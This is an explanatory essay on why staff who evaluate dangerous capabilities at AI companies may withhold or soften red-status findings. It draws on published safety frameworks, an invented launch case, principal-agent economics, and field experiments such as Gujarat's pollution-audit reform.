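# Incentives that discourage AI safety staff from reporting red status

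## What a red status is and what it can cost the person who reports it

A red status is a report that a risk, a test result or a safeguard is outside its agreed limit and needs a decision from someone senior. Amber means close to the limit, and green means within it. Managers of large projects use the three colours routinely, and red ratings are not unusual. NISTA, the British government's authority on major projects, reported 34 red ratings among the 189 projects in its portfolio for 2025-26, with 109 amber and 29 green. A red rating of this kind draws attention to a problem without accusing anyone.

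Companies that build the most capable AI models ask some of their staff for the same sort of answer. These people test whether a new model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, and whether the safeguards around it hold. The limits come from the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. Red reporting means giving a red status through the company's own channels, as part of one's job. It differs from whistleblowing, which means disclosing wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel, usually after ordinary reporting has failed.

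A red status reported shortly before a launch can delay the launch, cost the company money and damage the career of the person who reported it. Four pressures therefore work against honest red reports: the launch deadline, pay that depends on shipping, the career damage that comes from being a blocker (a person whose finding or refusal to sign holds up a launch), and managers who soften a warning before it reaches the board. Softening a warning means rewording, summarising or reordering it so that it looks less serious than its author judged it to be.

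### From the evaluator to the board

A finding usually starts with the evaluator who runs the test, then goes to a team lead, a safety committee, the chief executive, and finally a committee of the board. Escalation means passing the finding to a level with the authority to act on it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the upper part of this route. Before deployment, every model it covers goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has reached that level, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which means slower work such as laboratory studies or having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model.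 If the model has reached that level, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards and recommends whether to deploy. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

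Other companies arrange the steps differently. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, then receive the decision, the report and the comments. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases at Google DeepMind. It also describes a council on which senior managers sit with directors of the parent company, Alphabet.

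Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains something close to an amber status. The laboratory sets "alert thresholds" that warn when a model is approaching a critical capability level. When a model reaches one, staff assess how near it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If they judge the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert came too early, but it is also convenient when a launch is near, and an outsider would have trouble telling which reason applied. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on these rules, similarly criticises them for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

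Auditors use the standard three lines model to sort the roles involved. The first line builds and runs the product, the second line (risk and compliance staff, for example) checks the first, and the third line is internal auditors, who answer to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies the model to AI companies, in part to help their boards oversee management.

A safety evaluator belongs mostly in the second line of the Three Lines Model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which maintains the model, stated in an earlier paper that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a new version replaced that paper in July 2026. The second line's position has not changed much. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026)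 summarises the second line's work as expertise, monitoring and challenge "in support of management".

### Nine days before a launch

In an invented case, a model scores 68 per cent on an automated test of laboratory troubleshooting nine days before its planned release. The company's limit is 60 per cent. The evaluator reads the answers, finds them sound, and concludes that they would give real help to a novice with bad intentions. The company has a filter that should block such questions, but nobody has tested it against people who know how to get round filters. She judges the status to be red and thinks the launch should wait.

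The deadline puts pressure on her before any manager does. The launch is in nine days, which is enough time to repeat the test, which takes a day, but not for a proper study with outside biologists, which takes three weeks. The repeat would give weaker evidence, so anyone who wants better evidence before calling the result red will end up waiting until after the launch.

She also has financial reasons not to report red. Suppose part of her bonus depends on the model shipping this quarter, and much of her savings is in company shares. She may lose only a modest amount directly from one three-week delay. But her manager and the head of product have bonuses that depend on the same date, and both will have a say in her next performance rating.

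On Wednesday she takes the result to her team lead. He reasonably asks whether the test questions leaked into the training data and whether the scoring was too generous. He also remembers reporting a red last spring that turned out to be a false alarm, after which the product staff stopped inviting him to planning meetings. The career risk of blocking affects him more than her. He asks her to call the result amber until they have repeated the test. On Thursday the repeat gives 64 per cent, still over the limit. In his summary he writes that one test out of five came out moderately above its indicative level and that a repeat was lower.

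All of that is true, but it leaves out the evaluator's judgement that the launch should wait and the fact that nobody has properly tested the filter.

The safety committee meets on Friday with a two-page paper on all five tests. The paper recommends release with closer monitoring, followed by a study by biologists. On Monday the chief executive, who has customers waiting and a rival about to release a model, reads one paragraph recommending release with added monitoring, and approves it. On Tuesday he tells the board committee that the biology scores have risen somewhat and that the team has strengthened its monitoring. The model goes out on Thursday. Managers have softened the finding at each handover, and the board committee heard it from the person with the most at stake in the launch. Real boards can be in the same position. OpenAI's leadership, for example, briefs the company's Safety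 and Security Committee on the evaluations for major releases. This arrangement is normal and isn't evidence that anyone has softened a finding, but softening could happen at that step.

Suppose the evaluator had refused the amber status and got her three weeks. Everyone in the company would know the date had moved, and many would know why. If the biologists then found the model harmless, she would have caused a three-week delay for nothing. If they confirmed her fears, the company would fix the filter and the attack would not happen, so her colleagues would see the delay but not the disaster it prevented. Retaliation covers any penalty for having reported, including dismissal, demotion, lower pay and exclusion. A colleague who quietly leaves her off the next project may not even think of it as a penalty.

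### Silence, softening and overruling

The invented warning failed in a particular way, and neighbouring failures are easy to mistake for it.

The company could have skipped the test, or run it without deciding what score would count as too high. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published rules, found that one provider planned to measure its models' accuracy on public biology benchmarks but did not say what level would be concerning. An evaluator there could report a score but would have no limit to compare it with.

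Or the company might have looked, and the evaluator might have seen the 68 but left it in a spreadsheet. Her silence would have left her managers unaware of the result. In the case described here, she did report it, but her managers softened her report, so the chief executive learned of a milder finding than the one she had made.

If he had instead read her own page, with both scores, the untested filter and her view that the launch should wait, and then released the model anyway, he would have overruled her. That may be a legitimate decision. Somebody has to weigh risks against benefits, companies give that job to the chief executive, and evaluators are sometimes wrong. He might reasonably think the filter is good enough, or point out that a rival's model already gives the same help, so holding his own back would protect nobody. This last argument deserves some suspicion, because companies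 in a race can nearly always make it. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its trust when such reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

A decision to overrule a red status is legitimate only if the person making it has seen the full finding. The decision can still be a bad one, and an evaluator whom executives overrule every time may well stop reporting. Still, different reporting failures need different remedies. Protecting an evaluator from retaliation does little if she already speaks freely but her manager rewrites her reports, and direct access to the board will not help if nobody ran the test.

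Research on ordinary projects finds more than one of these failures in the same organisations. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* warns that many employees put a positive spin on what they tell senior management, and that senior executives often ignore the bad news they receive. According to CBIA's summary, *So How's the Project Going?*, the article draws on 14 earlier investigations and attributes the spin mainly to employees having less power than the people they report to. Either habit could explain why a board heard nothing alarming.

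### Why a safety finding softens more easily than a late delivery

People distort delivery reports too. Microsoft's *There's No Room For Watermelons*, a post on an engineering blog, describes the problem of projects that are green on the outside and red on the inside because staff report the status they think managers want. Project colours also depend partly on judgement, and NISTA tells its reviewers to use their professional judgement even where there is no clear evidence either way. But once the delivery date arrives, anyone can see whether the product is there, and a manager who reported green has to explain if it isn't.

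There is no clear moment when a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI's threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021, which no single score can determine. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. The company decides by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. The companies are being honest about a young science, but this uncertainty also means that a manager who changes "over the limit" to "moderately elevated" can usually defend the change as a difference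 of expert opinion, and may believe that it is one.

The evidence is also incomplete. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Missing evidence need not count in favour of launching. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. When a company follows such a rule, doubt counts towards red and the status is harder to soften. Otherwise, whoever is writing the summary a few days before the launch tends to have to decide how to treat doubt.

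The harm from wrongly softening a red status may never come, or may come in a form that nobody can trace. Suppose that each wrongly softened red carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. A company could soften twenty of them and still have a 98 per cent chance that nothing would go wrong. If nothing did, its managers would have twenty cases that seemed to show that the evaluators worry too much. If an attack did follow months later, investigators would have to show that the attacker used this model, that it gave help the attacker could not have found elsewhere, and that a different sentence in a two-page paper would have stopped the release.

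### The evidence, and the trouble with comparisons

Softening leaves few traces, so no single kind of evidence settles how common it is or what prevents it. Economic models can show when a rational employee benefits from staying silent, but not how often employees do so. Experiments and company data can isolate the effect of a bonus or a penalty, though generally with less at stake than in a major launch. Official inquiries into banks, air crashes and spaceflight accidents draw on internal documents and sworn testimony, so they are the best source on how a warning changed as it moved up the organization. But they start from disasters, so they reveal little about the warnings that worked. Accounts from AI companies, some of which describe real launch disputes, are the most direct evidence but also the least complete, because they often come from one side. Laws and company policies record promises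 but do not show whether anyone kept them.

At banks and aircraft makers, as at AI companies, an employee with a technical finding depends on managers who want the product out. But the resemblance has limits. The IIA notes that regulated financial institutions in particular are required by law to have reporting lines that give those who check the work some independence from management. AI companies still largely design their own reporting lines. A bank can eventually count its losses. An aircraft maker works to a regulator's standards, and investigators can examine the wreckage after a crash. AI companies mostly write their own limits and revise them often (Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026), so anyone investigating a disputed launch would first have to establish which limit applied at the time.

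## Economic models of why employees withhold bad news

Economists usually treat withheld bad news as a problem between a principal, who wants a job done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about how it is going. The principal cannot watch everything, so she needs a contract that makes it in the agent's interest to work well and report honestly. These models assume that everyone chooses the option that leaves them better off.

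### One evaluator's choice in numbers

Suppose the evaluator from the invented launch would lose $40,000 in bonus by reporting red, and another $60,000 over her career through slower promotion and duller projects. These figures are also invented. If she reports green when the truth is red, she loses $500,000, but only if harm follows and somebody traces it to her. If harm follows 30 per cent of the time and somebody traces it to her in 10 per cent of those cases, her expected loss from a false green is $500,000 × 0.30 × 0.10, or $15,000, which is $85,000 less than she would lose by reporting red.

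The 30 per cent is generous. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, the expected loss would be 50.

A protection has to change at least one of these terms, and half of them cannot close the gap alone:

| Term | Now | Value at which red costs her no more than a false green |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus she loses by reporting red | 40,000 | No value is enough: at zero, red still costs 60,000 |
| Career value she loses | 60,000 | No value is enough: at zero, red still costs 40,000 |
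| Chance that harm follows | 30% | No value is enough: certain harm would cost her only 50,000 |
| Chance that somebody traces it to her | 10% | 67% |
| Her loss if they do | 500,000 | 3.3 million |
| Payment for an honest red | 0 | 85,000 |

If a company only cut the link between the employee's bonus and the launch, it would remove 40 per cent of the cost of reporting red, which would not be enough to change her decision. A perfect rule against retaliation would also fail if the bonus link stayed. Together, the two measures would have to bring the cost down from 100,000 to below 15,000. Heavier penalties are limited by how much she has to lose, which is probably less than 3.3 million.

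Modest changes work better in combination. If her bonus no longer depends on the date and the career loss falls by half, reporting red costs her 30,000. The chance of tracing then only has to rise to just over 20 per cent. A signed, dated record of who gave each rating might be enough.

### Why pay for shipping crowds out fault-finding

Companies tie bonuses to launch dates partly because anyone can check a date. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled how paying for the measurable part of a job affects the rest of it.

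In their model, an employee divides his effort among several tasks. The employer sees noisy measures of some of them and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each measured result. The employee dislikes risk, so the noisier the measure, the more the employer must pay him to accept a bonus that depends on it. Effort on one task can also make effort on another harder, as when an hour spent on the launch leaves less time for testing. The model also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which most earlier models left out.

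Let shipping be the measured task and fault-finding the task that nobody can measure. If the agent puts some effort into both, the best bonus rate for shipping is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on shipping, and B₂ is the same for fault-finding. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task gets more burdensome as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one adds to the burden of the other. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure of shipping. The denominator only makes the bonus smaller, but the numerator can bring it to zero. For example, the best bonus for shipping is zero if extra fault-finding is worth twice as much as extra shipping and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂. If fault-finding is worth more than that, the employer would ideally charge the agent for shipping.

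In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time and work carefully, but can measure only the finishing date. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. With any bonus for punctuality, he would put all his effort into finishing on time, because an hour spent on care earns him nothing. On a fixed wage, he has no reason to prefer one task to the other and will divide his time as the owner asks. Commercial building contracts often include clauses about timely completion, which they attribute to commercial buyers being better able to specify and monitor quality.

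Fault-finding at an AI company is hard to measure. A month without a red report may mean that the AI model is sound or that the evaluator was careless. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model therefore supports paying safety testers a salary without bonuses. They also show that an employer should assign hard-to-measure tasks and easily measured tasks to different workers, and keep strong bonuses for the easily measured work. An AI company could therefore give launch bonuses to product engineers but not to evaluators.

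This would deal with the 40,000 but not with the 60,000. The two workers in the model don't rate or promote each other, whereas the people with launch bonuses at an AI company may well have a say in the evaluator's career. The model is also mainly about attention, and its agent stops looking for faults rather than hiding one he has found. That fits a company that skips a test better than it fits an evaluator who already has a score of 68. The two economists come closest to discussing dishonesty in a footnote about a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her pupils answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own rating.

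### Paying for early warning

*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models an agent who already has the bad news when he reports to his employer. The employer offers a contract, and the agent then chooses high or low effort, which the employer can't see. The agent then privately learns how likely the project is to succeed. He reports a likelihood, truthfully or not, and the employer decides whether to cancel the project. If it goes ahead, both learn the outcome.

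When the employer cannot cancel the project, she pays nothing extra for honesty, because she pays according to the outcome and the agent has no reason to lie about what is coming. If she can cancel and does so after a warning, she never learns whether the project would have failed or whether the agent had worked hard on it. She still has to pay him something for the warning, or he will keep quiet and hope the project succeeds. The best contract therefore has three levels of pay. The agent gets the most if the project succeeds, the least if it goes ahead and fails, and an amount in between if he warns her and she cancels.

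Suppose a project gains 420,000 if it succeeds and loses 420,000 if it fails, and the agent receives a bonus of 40,000 if it succeeds. The employer breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of success, but under suitable assumptions about how much effort matters, her best policy is to cancel only below 40 per cent. An agent at exactly 40 per cent must be indifferent between warning her and gambling on the bonus, so she has to pay 0.4 × 40,000, or 16,000, for a warning. An agent who sees a 20 per cent chance of success expects only 8,000 from staying silent, so he warns her and takes the 16,000.

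Projects with a 40 to 50 per cent chance of success lose money on average. At 45 per cent the expected loss is 42,000, so the employer would rather cancel once she has heard the agent's estimate. But she does better by committing in advance not to cancel these projects. Pay doesn't depend on effort when a project is cancelled, so if she cancelled more of them she would have to raise the success bonus to keep the agent working. If she can't make her commitment credible, she may prefer not to ask for warnings at all. Levitt and Snyder found that one way to solve this problem is to let the agent decide whether to cancel. With the same three levels of pay, he stops exactly the projects she would have committed to stop.

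The economic argument for letting some losing projects run is weak when a red status means that an AI model is dangerous. In the economists' model, the employer bears the loss from a bad project, so she may reasonably accept some of it to keep her staff working. But people outside the company would bear much of the harm from an AI model that helps someone build a weapon, and they gain nothing from the staff's stronger incentives.

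The evaluator also did not build the model. Warnings are expensive in this theory because the person giving one may have caused the problem by slacking. Levitt and Snyder point out that independent auditors have no such reason to hide bad news until they discover that they missed something earlier. An evaluator who passed last year's model with the same untested filter is in that position. Levitt and Snyder add that a manager may hire an outside consultant to support a view he already holds.

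The size of the middle payment also depends on how likely a failure is to be discovered. For the evaluator, the chance of harm is 30 per cent and the chance that anyone traces it is 10 per cent, so if she says nothing, she keeps her 40,000 bonus 97 per cent of the time. A payment for the warning would have to be 38,800 to match that, plus compensation for the damage to her career. The simplest way to achieve this is to pay her the same whether or not the model ships, as the builder's contract ended up doing.

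### Agreeing with the boss

When nobody finds out whether a warning was right, a superior has little to judge it by except his own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that rate workers subjectively and found that the rating gives workers a reason to conform. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism simply. A boss wants to know some quantity, such as how dangerous a model is. He has a rough estimate, and his employee can work to get a better one. He can't see how hard she works, and nobody will ever know the true figure, so he rewards her for coming close to his estimate. This encourages work, because a careful estimate will usually be nearer the truth and so nearer his, but she can get closer still by finding out what he thinks.

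Suppose an evaluator's tests put the danger at eight on a ten-point scale, and her team lead has made clear that he thinks it is four. If he rates her by how closely her findings match his own view, a report of five or six earns her a better rating than an eight. She can lower the score without writing anything she knows to be false, by giving a little more weight to the possibility that the test questions leaked into the training data. This model describes the softening of reports more closely than the other two do, and it requires no launch bonus, only a rating from someone who already has a view. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest.

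Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, secures both effort and truth. This answers Prendergast's view that a firm must choose between the two, as a general claim about contracts, but an ordinary performance review falls short of an optimal contract. Competition for promotion can make matters worse. Cummins and Nyman (2013) modelled employees competing for a prize and found that they may lean too far towards preconceived opinions. Paying each employee under an individual contract eased the problem.

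Overcoming Bias raises a different objection to Prendergast's model. In the model, a sensible boss hides his opinion until the employee has reported, because an employee who knows the boss's opinion has less reason to work. But real bosses with yes men tend to announce their opinions. One explanation in the post is that most bosses have bosses too. A manager whose staff visibly disagree with him looks incompetent to his superiors, so he lets his staff know what to think, and his own boss may have similar reasons not to examine this closely. If this is right, asking evaluators to file their ratings before any manager has commented would help, but managers would be unenthusiastic about the rule.

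### Three managers and a board

An honest report from the evaluator still has to pass through the people above her. Suppose three managers stand between her and the board, and each passes on a true red unsoftened 70 per cent of the time. Only about 34 per cent of true reds (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) then reach the board unsoftened, even though no manager is especially timid or dishonest.

To see the effect on the greens, suppose 20 of 100 launches deserve a red, nobody raises false alarms, and the board sees every softened red as a green. About 7 of the 20 reach the board as reds. The other 13 arrive as greens, along with the 80 launches that deserve one, so about 14 per cent of the 93 greens hide a true red. Without any reports, the board could have put the risk at 20 per cent for each launch. A green report lowers that only to 14 per cent, but directors who take green at face value will think the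 risk is zero.

Better managers would help, but they would have to improve a lot. If each passed on 90 per cent of true reds, about 6 per cent of greens would still be true reds. Getting that share below 5 per cent would require each manager to pass on more than 92 per cent. A second reporting route can do as well without any change in the managers. Suppose the evaluator also sends her own page straight to the board, and it arrives 70 per cent of the time whatever the managers do. A true red then reaches the board by at least one route in about 80 per cent of cases, and the share of greens that are true reds falls to just under 5 per cent.

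The weak point of this calculation is the phrase "whatever the managers do", because people in one company share a launch date, a bonus plan and a mood. When everyone badly wants to ship, each manager might pass on only half of the true reds. Only one in eight would then reach the board, and 18 per cent of greens would hide a red, so the board would learn almost nothing from a green when it most needed to. An evaluator under the same pressure may also not send her page. Bénabou's *Groupthink* gives a reason to expect such moods to spread. In its model, people who would rather not think about bad prospects choose how to interpret signs of trouble, and denial is contagious when it harms others. If colleagues' denial worsens a manager's own prospects, he has more to avoid thinking about.

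### When the penalty for silence is too high

Better tracing and heavier penalties both discourage silence by raising the expected penalty for it. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed how an employer or a government can overdo this, using the example of money laundering. A bank pays to check a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. The bank can then file a report, at a small cost. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and uses this to decide how hard to investigate. If the government later proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

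With a very low fine, the bank doesn't bother to check transactions. With a moderate fine, it checks them and reports only the suspicious ones. With a high fine, it reports everything, since even a transaction that looks clean might turn out to be criminal. Suppose 20 per cent of transactions are criminal and the bank's signal is right 80 per cent of the time. When the bank reports selectively, half of the reported transactions are criminal, against 6 per cent of the rest. When it reports everything, 20 per cent of the reported transactions are criminal, which the government already knew. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank is paying for checks and reports that nobody can use.

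The evaluator could also end up reporting red too often. If reporting red costs her 100,000 and any harm has a 10 per cent chance of being traced to her, a penalty of 3.3 million leads her to report red when she puts the chance of harm above 30 per cent. A penalty of 33 million lowers that threshold to 3 per cent, which may cover every model the company makes. Generous protection can have the same effect. If the penalty stays at the original 500,000 but reporting red costs her only 5,000, the threshold is 10 per cent. If reporting red costs her nothing, she does so whenever she sees any chance of harm.

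Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and even a fee for each report. An evaluator who loses 100,000 by reporting red already pays a fee that is far too large. But the argument supports keeping some small burden on reporting, such as having to write up the evidence and defend it to colleagues.

US figures fit the theory. According to Takáts, fines rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks and other deposit-takers increased their filings by an average of about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001, so the figures are suggestive at most.

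Italian evidence is mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections and found that inspections increased reporting, and not only of low-quality cases. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concluded that Italian bankers probably were over-reporting from 2009 to 2012. It also cites earlier research on the Netherlands, where over-reporting fell and the quality of the reports rose. Pressure to report can evidently produce more good reports as well as more useless ones, and the theory alone is not enough to predict which effect will be larger.

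An AI company's board can study each report more closely than the government in this model can. American banks were filing hundreds of thousands of reports a year, too many to study each one closely. A board that considers a dozen launches a year can read the page explaining each red rating, including how sure the evaluator is and why. Excessive red ratings are more dangerous if the board sees only the colour, because directors will get used to launching on red if evaluators mark every model red as a precaution.

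### What duty and reputation add

The first calculation implies that no evaluator would ever report red, but many safety staff do speak up, so the calculation leaves something out. For example, OpenAI treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. Its staff must have passed on that inconvenient doubt, and its leaders acted on it.

Employees may report bad news despite the incentives because most people dislike putting their name to something they believe is false, and dislike it more when their profession exists to prevent harm. Some economists have built this dislike into their models. Alger and Renault, who study employers dealing with agents of uncertain honesty, describe an earlier tax model in which some taxpayers declare their income truthfully whatever the incentive. *A Generalized Principal Agent Model With Lying Costs* instead treats dishonesty as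 a personal cost that the agent weighs against the money.

Suppose reporting a false green would trouble the evaluator as much as losing 30,000. With the 15,000 she already expects to lose, silence now costs her 45,000. Without protection, reporting red would cost her 100,000, so she stays quiet. But if the company cuts the link between her bonus and the launch and halves the damage to her career, reporting red costs her 30,000 and she does it. The same two measures would fail with someone who felt no duty, because silence would cost that person only 15,000. Protections therefore only need to reduce the loss from reporting enough for a reasonably conscientious person to accept it, which is much easier than making honesty profitable for someone who feels no duty. A company that relies only on staff who would report whatever the consequences will lose the others' warnings.

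Duty does less to prevent softening bad news than to prevent lying about it. An evaluator who writes "green" when she believes "red" knows she is lying, but a manager can soften her wording using only true sentences and may feel little guilt. If so, duty has the most effect on the first report and less each time the report is passed up.

Concern for reputation can either encourage or discourage reporting red. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu describe an employee who alone knows how good her information is. She may defy an instruction to show her ability, while another employee may conform because he treats the instruction as evidence. An evaluator known for catching real faults might therefore gain from reporting red, and the 60,000 career loss could shrink or even become a benefit. She would also be more reluctant to raise an alarm on weak evidence, which gives some protection against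 false alarms. But this reputation depends on other people learning that she was right. If a delay works, her colleagues may never see the harm it prevented, and people outside the company probably won't hear about the red status.

Incentive pay may also weaken employees' sense of duty. Sliwka, an economist at the University of Bonn, modelled a workforce in which some people keep agreements without supervision and others follow what they believe everyone else does. Strong incentives suggest to the second group that their colleagues do not keep agreements, and they may then stop keeping their own. *A Generalized Principal Agent Model With Lying Costs* describes a similar "vicious circle", in which widespread incentive contracts signal distrust and so reduce people's reluctance to lie. If either mechanism is at work in an AI company, a launch bonus adds 40,000 to the cost of honestly reporting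 red and also makes staff less uncomfortable about falsely reporting green.

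## Experiments and company data on pay, retaliation and honest reporting

The economic models suggest that an employee will report more honestly if her pay does not depend on what she reports, if somebody may check her report, and if losing her job would hurt her less. Researchers have tested all three ideas, mostly on people outside AI safety, such as pollution auditors, loan officers and workers who complain about unsafe workplaces.

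Experiments give stronger evidence of cause than company data do. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who works under a new rule, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the rule. Company data seldom involve random assignment. If banks with powerful risk officers lose less money, the risk officers may be the reason, or cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. Economists call the second possibility selection, and company data rarely rule it out completely.

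### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution, and sends the results to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays him. On paper, the regulator recertifies each audit team every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose his certificate.

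Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Under the existing one, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

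The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose just under half of them by lot and changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use him.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges revisited a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
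- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories still audited under the old rules. Only 56 per cent of the rechecked readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 84 per cent as within them. Roughly 29 per cent of readings were falsely reported as within the limits. Under the new rules, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

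The readings for airborne particles show how the auditors had gone about it. Very few factories really emit just under the limit, but the auditors reported that most of them did:

| Share of particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

A reading just under the limit passes without looking suspiciously low. Some of the rechecked factories were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, presumably because it was cheaper to write down a standard passing figure than to measure. The new rules reduced the bunching of reported readings just under the limit but did not end it.

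A company with enough test results could look for the same pattern in its own records. If its limit is 60 per cent and its models keep scoring 57 or 58, somebody should repeat the tests. If the company launches only a few models a year, though, those scores could easily be due to chance.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, at different factories. The same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from honest firms volunteering for the better-paid work. It also did not come from auditors having more money in general, because that would have improved their work at every factory. About three in ten factories filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison, but the drop in false readings was about the same after adjusting for the kinds of factory that failed to file.

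The factories also cut their pollution under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary.) Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants were the most likely to be penalised if their pollution was reported accurately. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure notice or ordered the power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings only slightly over the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent.

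Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where somebody was likely to act on them. At an AI company, better reporting of red status would probably achieve little if the chief executive overruled every red rating.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the reformed group received all four. Duflo and colleagues considered the sample too small to test the changes separately, and argue that some would fail alone. An auditor who was paid more but not rechecked could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. Rechecks would do less if factories could still choose their auditors, since auditors known for leniency would still win business. A randomly assigned auditor might still skip the measurements if the fee did not cover them.

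Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the accuracy bonus cannot explain the whole effect. When the bonus began, their reported readings rose by a further 0.257 standard deviations compared with the other group. The bonus probably caused this rise, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else might have changed at the same time.

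The evidence that the rechecks mattered is weaker. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a reading rechecked at a factory under the old rules became more accurate at such factories, apparently because they realised that somebody might check them there too.

Random rechecks could strongly deter false greens because they can catch one before it causes harm. The invented evaluator's expected loss from a false green was 15,000, because she paid a penalty only if somebody traced harm to her. If a second team repeated a random fifth of all safety tests and always caught a false green, and she lost 500,000 when it did, her expected loss would be at least 100,000, which is what an honest red costs her. A company would probably punish her less if no harm had followed, so the real deterrent would be weaker, but it would still be much stronger than the original 15,000.

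AI companies could copy most of the Gujarat package. Somebody outside the product team could choose who evaluates a model, and the evaluator's pay could come from a budget the product team does not control. Rechecking might be easier than in Gujarat, because a second team can rerun an automated test on the same version of the model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

Rechecking can only confirm numbers, though, so it would have found nothing wrong in the invented launch, where the scores were reported honestly but the managers left out the evaluator's judgement.

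The auditors were also outsiders with several clients, whereas an evaluator has one employer and sees the same colleagues every day. But some evidence from inside a single company supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on a credit rating agency, where an internal surveillance team rated complex debt products more accurately than the more commercially minded ratings team. The gap between the two teams' ratings predicted later downgrades. Selection could explain the difference in accuracy, since the surveillance team may have been better at the work for other reasons.

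By a tentative estimate, the reform in Gujarat cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. It is uncertain whether the reform would have lasted. Duflo and colleagues followed it for two years and warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### Loan officers who try again

Factory auditors had clients to please. Loan officers can have a simpler motive, when their pay depends on how many loans they make.

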